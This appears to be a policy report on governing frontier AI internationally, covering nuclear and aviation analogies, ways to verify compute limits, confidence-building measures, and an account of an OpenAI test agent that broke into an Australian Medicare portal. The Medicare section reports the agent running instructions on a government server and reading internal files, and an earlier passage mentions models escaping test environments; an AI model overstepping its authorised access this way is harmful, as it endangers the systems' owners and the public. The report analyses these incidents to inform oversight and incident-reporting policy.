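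Critics think the nuclear comparison hides what makes AI difficult to govern. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised by the Romanian outlet Digi24 in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, argues that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the parts of an AI system. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives build AI and move faster than regulators. Private ownership also helps regulators, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that companies must obey the law in a way that states need not, and that even countries that lag in technology can fine a firm like Google billions of dollars. This advantage would shrink if governments took over the most powerful projects.

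The money at stake is another obstacle. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, guessed that the AI industry is around thirty times larger than industries that states have restricted before. He answered this objection by arguing, as Katzke and Futerman do, that an out-of-control superintelligence would endanger its owner too. That argument will persuade only governments that already take the danger seriously.

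Civilian and military uses are also harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% for a power station or 90% for a bomb, but an AI model that finds flaws in a company's software for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. Armed forces would not willingly show inspectors their AI tools for cyberattacks. Unlike a missile, which still works after inspectors have counted it, a cyberweapon loses most of its value once the target knows which flaw it exploits.

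Companies also release AI to the public. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a powerful capability for anyone to use and improve. It compares the heads of AI companies to an American president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, since each can make a fateful decision alone. But the harm from an AI release would come later and through other people's actions, which makes it harder to foresee.

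Finally, AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Models from several companies have escaped their test environments, but according to *Foreign Affairs*, these incidents have not yet caused large-scale harm, are remote from most people's lives, and are unlikely to create lasting pressure for strict oversight. That may be right, but Hiroshima did not produce an agreement either. The Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months of the bombing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another two decades. Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit what they can do.

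### The aviation alternative

Some people would rather copy the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In 1944 more than fifty countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for postwar air travel. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The United States, which had far more aircraft, wanted open competition. The countries at the conference never settled this, and left landing rights largely to deals between pairs of countries. But they did agree on common technical standards for things like weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO keeps the standards up to date, and national regulators enforce them.

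An AI agency on this model would set standards for testing and reporting incidents, and leave chip exports to other negotiations. The United States and China could join without first settling who is ahead. Aviation investigators try to find out why an accident happened rather than whom to punish, so pilots and airlines have less reason to hide mistakes. AI companies might likewise report more near misses if honest reports did not expose them to lawsuits.

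The standards have force because countries can close their airspace. The United States, for example, bars airlines that do not meet its safety standards. Governments could similarly keep uncertified AI products out of their markets. That would pressure companies that sell abroad, but have little effect on a military laboratory or someone who downloads a model at home.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support rules of this kind for civilian AI but do not think they can stop a military race. The Chicago Convention supports their point, because it applies only to civil aircraft and did nothing to slow the competition in bombers and missiles that followed. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to start airline service between their cities in 1968 without first ending that competition.

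## Could states check compliance with an AI agreement?

Under a nonproliferation deal, governments could do much of the checking at their own borders. If the United States and China limited themselves as well, each would have to convince the other that its data centres were not doing forbidden work. The obvious way is to let inspectors in, but they may learn other things too, so even a state that keeps its word has a reason to refuse.

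### What inspections give away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because the access needed to verify compliance may also show a rival where to strike. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a state could remove that fear by giving its rival enough access. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the agreement.

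A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can clash. State B is tempted to arm in secret. It gives up 1 point to make an attempt, which has a 10% chance of success. Success would be worth 40 points, so B expects to gain 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3 points. B also loses the agreement, worth 10 points, if the attempt succeeds (because State A then notices) or if it fails and A's monitors catch it. If the monitors catch a failed attempt with probability *d*, B's expected loss from losing the agreement is (0.1 + 0.9*d*) × 10, or 1 + 9*d*. B will comply only if this loss is at least 3 points, which requires *d* to be at least about 22%.

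Now suppose that A is 5 points better off keeping the agreement than attacking, but that every 10 percentage points of detection also give A information worth 2 points in an attack. A will keep the agreement as long as *d* is below 25%, which leaves a narrow range that suits both. If the information is worth 3 points, A's limit falls to about 17%, and no level of monitoring suits both.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in past cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had little left to hide, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This may not be the whole explanation, since Saddam also wanted Iran to stay unsure about his weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits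 without inspections. The naval treaty of 1922 avoided the problem because spies could track battleships.

States sometimes accept intrusive inspection. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead a government to risk an agreement with intensive verification even when it expects deception.

### Nuclear material, CFCs and AI

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector might learn by accident. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, and the table shows some of their results and their prediction for AI.

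| | **Few uses** | **Uses throughout the armed forces or economy** |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since about 1970) | States rely on spies or restricted visits (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear material) | A "dead zone" where agreements fail (cyberweapons, drones, AI) |

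An enrichment plant can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to look closely. But they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from visiting a power station. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

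CFCs are not on the list because they are not weapons. Checking compliance only required telling a banned chemical from a legal one, not military uses from civilian ones. A laboratory can do this even with air sampled in another country. Industry used CFCs almost everywhere, but a country's production and trade totals revealed few secrets.

Both variables make limits on AI hard to verify. Any sign that a model has a military purpose lies deep in its code and data. Armed forces and companies are adopting AI for so many tasks that inspecting one system could expose others. Vaynman and Volpe expect "insurmountable challenges" for limits on military AI. They suggest that governments restrict behaviour instead, though other states could then respond to a violation only after it had caused harm.

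That forecast may be too pessimistic for limits on frontier AI in general. A cap on the computing power used for training applies whatever the model is for, so inspectors would need to recognise a large training run but not determine whether it was military. Technologies can also become easier or harder to monitor over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched its satellites with the same rockets and refused inspections. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in silos while space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, and each side could tell them apart by satellite. Satellites themselves became harder to monitor as their uses multiplied, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Much of the research on AI verification tries to make AI easier to monitor, with equipment that lets inspectors check compliance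 while revealing little else.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four tasks in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. For a country's declared computing, inspectors must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test. Inspectors must also establish that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that no large hidden ones exist.

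A state that wanted to cheat would target the weakest of these four checks. If three of them would each catch 90% of violations and the fourth only 20%, the chance of detection would be closer to 20% than to 90%. Nuclear safeguards had this weakness in Iraq before 1991.

Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. This covers training frontier models and using them on a mass scale, but not small models or small-scale use, which governments could check only by intruding on far more people.

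### Chip registers

A register would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and track it to a data centre. Inspectors could then spot missing chips, which would limit how much computing power anyone could hide. The register would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is, which armed forces may consider sensitive, but it would not expose models or training data.

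The register could start with a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. The paper concludes that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. If a treaty covered less powerful chips, governments would also have to track the machines that make them.

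Chips already in use are harder to register, but their purchase leaves records. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that a company that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to avoid losing a large deduction. These records would do less to reassure a foreign rival, which would have to trust the government that holds them.

In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. American chips would therefore make up nearly all of the new entries, and a 1% error in counting them could be as large as Huawei's entire output.

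### Power and satellites

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips use 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the construction and measure the waste heat, and grid records may show their power demand.

Governments can now monitor large computing sites by satellite without anyone's consent, and this reveals little that a rival's satellites could not already see. Satellite images can show where a large site is, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the images only as a supplement to other checks.

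*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would make violations easier to find. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and allow new chips to be sent only there. Any large cluster found elsewhere would then be a violation, whatever it was computing.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a data centre could compare the chips with the register to find missing or unregistered machines, examine how the chips are connected, and put seals on the equipment. They might also learn how the building is guarded and how the company arranges its hardware, which would help a spy or a saboteur.

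Counting chips requires no new technology. In the verified-pause scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit independent monitors and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that American law should require companies to give such assessors the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These assessors could test which checks work in practice. But they would be subject to American law, and the US government would be very unlikely to give a Chinese official that much access to Anthropic. Inspectors from a rival state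 would probably have to examine the hardware and rely on automated checks of the models.

### Reports from the chips

Many AI chips already have security features that confirm which software they are running or keep their data encrypted. With further development, these features could record traces of a chip's work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. The analysis would also involve the most sensitive information, so the system would have to report only whether the work complied.

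The method is not ready for use between rivals. Each side would have to trust chips designed by the other side or its supplier, and companies might need to replace older chips that have insecure features. The two governments could instead attach monitoring devices that both had examined. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, and power meters would show how hard the chips were working. Some of these devices could be added to existing equipment, but engineers still have to design much of the technology and test whether it can withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it.

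Some proposals would go beyond reporting and let a chip block forbidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts these ideas by readiness. One is to limit the speed of connections between chips so that nobody could combine enough of them for frontier training. The paper rates this speculative, partly because nobody has calculated a limit that would stop such training and still allow ordinary scientific computing. Another is a chip that stops working unless its licence is renewed. The engineering needs more research, and the politics may be harder, because few governments would let a foreign body switch off their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

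### Re-running samples of training

Training a model is a long series of small adjustments to its weights. A developer could save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used in each interval. To test whether the declared training took place, inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations, and see whether they got the same weights. Power meters would help show whether the data centre had also done undeclared work.

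Suppose a developer declares 1,000 intervals of a training run and has falsified 20. If inspectors re-run 100 of them, using about a tenth of the original run's computing power, they have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false interval. If they re-run only 10, the chance is about 18%.

The inspectors' computers would have to handle the weights, data and code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small clusters that both sides guard, so that neither can take anything out. Nobody has built a trusted cluster for this purpose, and researchers still need better tests to detect data or code designed to mislead the check.

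Checking that a data centre runs only existing models raises similar problems. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes what its author would need to see before trusting such a check, such as a method that accounts for more than 95% of the computation or one that wipes the chips' memory every few minutes. The author knows of no prototype that meets that standard.

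### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large training run involves many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. A treaty could give them a confidential way to do so and protect them afterwards. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. These methods could reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre, and governments could introduce them quickly because they need no new technology. Staff might give away unrelated secrets, so Baker and colleagues favour private reports limited to the treaty's subject.

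How well whistleblowing would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments did not learn its full scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A Chinese engineer who reported a state programme would take a much greater risk than an American engineer, who can hire a lawyer and speak to Congress. The United States would therefore have reason to rely on whistleblowers less than China would.

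Intelligence agencies would keep monitoring other countries regardless of what the treaty said. They may find violations that inspectors miss, but a government often can't prove an accusation to others without exposing its source.

### Several weak checks

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers: chip features, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They conclude that each could eventually offer meaningful evidence on its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise recommends layering controls, on the grounds that people will probably get round any single one.

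If each of six checks had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But the checks might fail together. For example, a hidden data centre would have no official taps or meters, so only its staff or intelligence agencies could expose it.

The technical layers need years of work, and governments will have few tested tools if they wait for a crisis to fund this work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides, but they want the United States to speed up the development of verification so that distrustful parties can reach agreements if needed.

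### A limit that shrinks

As training methods improve, a fixed cap on computing power becomes less effective and dangerous training runs become harder to find. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much computation are dangerous. The table shows what it would take to train an equally capable model after three years, at two rates of improvement. It assumes 100 days of training on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly the speed of a good AI chip from 2022.

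| | **FLOP needed** | **Chips needed** |
|---|---|---|
| **When the treaty is signed** | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| **After three years, efficiency growing threefold a year** | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| **After three years, efficiency growing sixfold a year** | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

The significant quantity of plutonium does not shrink like this. If an AI treaty lowered its cap to keep up, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. At sixfold growth, the dangerous run would need far fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that under any policy, training runs may at some point become too small to police.

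A training cap also does not limit the gains from longer reasoning when a model is used, which Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, sees as a growing source of progress. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes between restrictions on training models, running them, and adapting finished ones through further training. Limits on training new models come too late if a dangerous one already exists. *The Closing Window* says governments would then have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

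*AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that today's models already help researchers build new ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability will take less time than the fifth before it. A treaty with a low cap, which stops development early, therefore leaves more time to respond to a violation. But it also covers smaller training runs, which are harder to find.

The warning time can shrink even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that countries may keep adding chips during a pause. If a secret project using a tenth of a country's chips would need twelve months to overtake the frozen frontier, a project using the same share would need only six months once the country had doubled its chips. A pause that allowed six months for detection and three for a response would be safe at first but unsafe after the doubling.

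The response may take longer than three months. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. A delay that long would make even excellent AI verification useless.

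### The "hardwired pause"

Under the ten-year pause that researchers proposed in October 2026, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run existing models. Companies would gradually retire their older training chips. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this would make AI more distinguishable, much as silos did for missiles. Inspectors could learn most of what they needed from the type of chip, without examining the models.

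Three of the researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen with Fithian and Wesley Holliday, argued in Mint that states could check compliance. Their argument relies on the concentrated supply chain for chips. Each of ASML's most advanced machines travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the mirrors all come from the German firm Zeiss. To go well beyond today's frontier, a cheat would have to commandeer hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and pretend to be using them for something else. The proposal would also allow internationally governed research sites to keep some training-capable chips for declared work.

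Early versions of the hardware exist. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites a chip from the start-up Taalas that has one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently built in. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than a frontier model, however. Companies have also had little reason to build such chips because new models appear every few months, but a pause would change that.

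The idea of targeting chips has reached the wider political debate. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, published in Fortune, Krueger (2026) wrote that governments could stop AI this way.

The existing stock of chips is an immediate problem. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. That many chips would be hard to hide, but they equal only about 1.5% of the American output estimated for 2026 alone (a rough comparison, because chips differ in power). The pause would therefore need an unusually complete count of existing chips, and inspectors would have to monitor the older ones with tools that Fithian says are still in development.

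The supply chain may also become less concentrated. According to AI Central, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, planned to double production of one generation of advanced chips in 2026 and was testing the next, using older machines that American controls were supposed to make inadequate. Fithian replies that China has tried harder than anyone to make everything at home and still depends on foreign parts. Even if that is true today, it could change during the ten years the pause has to last.

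Training efficiency matters more than either problem. If it tripled every year throughout the pause, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two at the end. If it grew 30% a year, the run would still take about 7,000. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers test new methods on the chips that the pause would remove. Eichengreen and his co-authors say only that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on such gains. *The Closing Window* would also restrict research into more capable AI, but inspectors can't check that restriction by counting, as they can with chips.

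The researchers also admit that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for a long pause, and that the companies with approved models could exploit their monopoly unless governments regulated them. They studied only the case in which each country wants to stop if it can confirm that the other has stopped.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on these checks but warns against relying on them alone. Governments could also verify that permitted training stays within agreed limits. Such verification is technically harder, but it would let some training continue, so a country would not have to choose between halting training completely and leaving the agreement.

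## What confidence-building measures have been proposed for AI?

Inspectors need an agreed limit to check compliance against, and the United States and China have not set one for frontier AI. The two countries could still tell each other more about how their systems behave and what has gone wrong. Researchers have proposed measures of this kind since about 2020, and in September 2026 the two governments took up one of them, the incident channel.

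### From autonomous boats to language models

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made an early proposal in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. They were concerned with armed forces rather than AI companies. An officer ordered to defend a disputed stretch of sea without starting a war can weigh those two goals against each other, but an autonomous boat follows its programming even when a human commander would have held back. Horowitz and Scharre also feared a "race to the bottom" on safety.

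One proposed measure is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air, similar to the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. If a drone boat rammed another country's patrol vessel, that country would want to know whether anyone had ordered the collision.

By 2023 attention had moved to the large models behind chatbots. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on them, and Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. They thought CBMs suited AI because governments can change or drop them as the technology develops, and because companies can carry out many of them without waiting for a treaty. The named contributors came from American and European companies, universities and think tanks, and none worked for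 a Chinese organisation, so their list of proposed measures is a guess at what Beijing might accept. The list contains no constraints on behaviour, which Puscas's UN study found are rare in multilateral talks.

### What each measure would reveal

The table applies the costly-signal test to the workshop's measures.

| Measure | What the other side would learn | Could a hostile state fake it? |
|---|---|---|
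| **Hotline** | Whether a person ordered a puzzling act | Easily. It can lie or not answer. |
| **Incident sharing** | What went wrong, and whether it was an accident | Partly. The victim can check the technical facts but not the motive. |
| **Model documentation** | What a model can do and how its developer tested it | Easily, unless outsiders can test the same model |
| **Content provenance** | Where a video or message came from | Often. Many marks are easy to remove or copy. |
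| **Joint testing** | How a particular model behaves under attack | Partly. It could bring a weaker model. |
| **Crisis simulations** | How the other side's officials might react | Partly. Players can hide their real plans. |
| **Dataset sharing** | Which requests the other side thinks a model should refuse | The data are open to inspection, but its own models may ignore them. |

A hotline for AI would be useful because people may not know who or what caused an incident. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had at first identified the plane as military. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged it to be civilian, but he trusted the system over his own judgment and did not speak up. Iran could hardly have learned this from the wreckage, but a caller could have explained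 it over a hotline. A caller could also falsely blame a machine for something a general ordered.

Model documentation is usually a system card, which describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. The card reveals little that would help a rival copy the model. However, it may describe a version that outsiders can't use, and a government might overstate the model's abilities in order to deter a rival, or understate them to avoid alarm. A more modest option is to publish the rules for approving military AI, as the Pentagon does for autonomous weapons, and name the officials responsible.

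Provenance tools attach a record of origin to a video or image. They matter in a crisis because a fake order can spread quickly. In March 2022, for example, a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Watermarks, the simplest such tool, are unreliable because saving an image in a compressed format removes some of them, and a forger can add one to a genuine picture to discredit it. Cryptographic signatures are harder to forge, and a foreign ministry could start signing its statements now without anyone else's agreement.

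In joint testing, or red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. NATO's cyber defence centre already runs a yearly network-attack exercise, which drew over 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Rivals would probably have to begin with crisis simulations, which don't require anyone to hand over a model.

The datasets the workshop had in mind contain dangerous requests, for example about chemical weapons, that developers use to teach models what to refuse. American arms-export rules restrict what companies can share with foreigners, so companies would have to share only public information. The United States and China also already have plenty of data and would gain little from exchanging it.

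A hostile state would give up very little by adopting most of these measures. Incident sharing looks more promising because the victim of an incident can check the report against its own evidence.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), OpenAI was testing an internal agent by having it research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and moved on to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the portal's server through the public page, then read parts of internal program files, listed file names and created a small test file. OpenAI found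 no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it during a review of past agent behaviour that followed the Hugging Face break-in, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

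OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company had access to senior people in government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government got no formal notice until the email.

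The 92 days from the breach to the Prime Minister's office fall into three parts, each of which needs a different remedy. The deadlines in the table are examples.

| Delay | Days | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach to discovery** | Up to 54 | A duty on developers to review the logs of internet-connected agents every week |
| **Discovery to notice** | At least 29 | A duty to report within 72 hours of first suspecting unauthorised access |
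| **Notice to senior officials** | 9 | A contact point with staff on duty day and night, who must pass reports on within a day |

If everyone had met these deadlines, the news would have taken at most 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 days. With the 72-hour rule alone, the email would have come by 15 August instead of 10 September. That rule would not have shortened the first and longest delay, because the company had not yet noticed anything to report.

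Australian law required none of this. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they decided for themselves whether to report such incidents and would welcome a duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This creates no duty yet and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027. Head Topics expects companies that report on time to get some protection from penalties, but the reporting period is still unclear.

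### Which incidents should count?

A reporting deadline does not help if the incident falls below the threshold for reporting. Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so a rule that covered only serious harm would not have required a report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has this weakness. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it counts loss of control as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured.

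A better test is what the agent did. Rules could require developers to report whenever one of their agents gets past an access control on a computer without permission. This would cover the Medicare portal but not two state government websites that OpenAI's models also visited, where Marles said they had seen only public information.

The threshold also has to keep the number of reports manageable. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a million involved odd behavior, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and the officials receiving them would soon stop reading them carefully.

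Shoker and colleagues left open what should count as an incident, but they distinguished dangerous new abilities, such as designing a chemical weapon, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The United States and China would find it hard to start with either, because reporting a new ability shows a rival what a country's models can do, and governments themselves sponsor some disinformation. Break-ins by runaway AI agents are a better first subject, because the victim may find the evidence anyway and both governments would want to know about them.

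### From a company to a rival government

Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead. OpenAI would tell an American office, which would tell a Chinese office, which would tell the ministry. Any of these steps could delay the warning, so the deadline should cover all of them.

Beijing would immediately notice that this route lets American officials learn of a security flaw in a Chinese server before China does, and that they could tell their intelligence agencies. Americans have the same worry about China. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires makers of network products to report security flaws to a ministry within two days, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence uses them. One solution would be for the company to notify both governments' contact points at the same time.

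The first message should go out within hours and contain only the time, the server and the flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours. The flaw in the Medicare portal was still there in mid-September, so anyone else could have used it while OpenAI was checking its facts. The company could send an explanation later.

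### Would the other side believe the report?

The victim can verify much of a report from its own records. For example, OpenAI's email mentioned the test file, so Services Australia could look for traces of it on the server. A match would confirm that the intrusion happened as described, but not that it was an accident. A spy agency could break in and blame a runaway agent if caught. The company could hand over the agent's instructions and logs, but a state that was lying could forge them.

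Reporting the flaw on the first day is stronger evidence of good faith, because a spy who did so would lose the way in. A report three months later is much less convincing, because a spy could already have copied everything worth having.

Once a channel for reporting accidents exists, the lack of a report is also evidence that an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose China finds an American AI agent on one of its servers and considers an accident and an attack equally likely. If companies report 80% of real accidents before the deadline and attackers send a false accident report 20% of the time, the chance that an unreported intrusion was an accident is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 20%. The table compares this with a case in which companies report only 40% of accidents in time because they overlook so many.

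| Share of accidents reported in time | Chance of an accident if a report arrives | Chance of an accident if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 80% | 20% |
| **40%** | 67% | 43% |

The more reliable the reporting channel is, the more an unreported intrusion looks like a deliberate attack. This could make a crisis worse if the company responsible hasn't noticed the intrusion, as OpenAI hadn't for up to 54 days. Each government should therefore be able to ask whether an intrusion came from the other side's companies, and get an answer by a deadline, before it treats the lack of a report as evidence of an attack.

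A government can fine a company for a false or late report, but neither the United States nor China can fine the other. The main penalty for such a report between them is that the country that received it will doubt the next one, even if that one is true and the crisis is worse. Shoker and colleagues mention that other industries use audits and trusted third parties to ensure accurate reporting. To use a third party, the United States and China would first have to find one that both trust.

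### Talks between experts

Much of the thinking about confidence-building measures between the US and China comes from Track II dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing run one on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes frequent meetings between technical experts in the two governments. The experts would exchange research and plans for assessing dangerous models, but would not negotiate. They might discuss red lines and restrictions on releasing models, but only after confidence-building had restored some trust. Export controls would be discussed in a separate forum.

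Keeping export controls off the agenda would suit the US government. But Chinese officials raised them at the 2024 talks in Switzerland, and they may see little point in a dialogue that excludes their main complaint.

Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, US Treasury officials proposed a narrower agenda of "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. Neither government would have to admit that its own AI programme is dangerous, but the agenda would also exclude the Medicare breach, which involved no terrorist or criminal.

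China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that the U.S. and Chinese governments are further apart on AI policy than at any time in the past decade, but that ties between researchers have proved resilient. The American AI plan of July 2025 directed agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which makes it hard for officials to adopt an idea from a joint workshop.

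RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that the United States benefits from keeping open the option of cooperating when conditions are better, and suggests five lines of effort for doing so. Other RAND researchers, who studied the race to AGI, think the groundwork for cooperation should start right away because it will not "emerge organically", according to a RAND newsletter.

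A willing president may not be enough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Otherwise they get "a channel rather than a process". Many leaders of American agencies also change every four years. The Medicare emails support this argument. Australia is on good terms with the United States, but after receiving the warning it took nine days to get it to the people in charge.

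### Helping a rival by accident

The 2023 workshop was optimistic that developers could share safety research without giving away how to build stronger models, on the grounds that these are separate kinds of research. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more doubtful. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips, such as China's.

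*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds two dangers: sensitive information could leak, and a partner could do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared equipment. It argues that the risk depends on the subject. By that standard, a short incident report is fairly safe, because it describes a failure and a security flaw in the victim's server. A full explanation of why the agent misbehaved would be riskier, since it might reveal how the company trains its models.

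Private ownership of AI companies creates a different obstacle. The US government can't pass on what OpenAI hasn't told it, so without a reporting law it depends on each company's goodwill. Chinese companies are less free to refuse their government, but it may still learn of problems late. Shoker and colleagues quote a researcher who says that in the Chinese system "the impulse is to not be blamed for a mistake". Protecting those who report on time, as Australia plans to do, could help in both countries.

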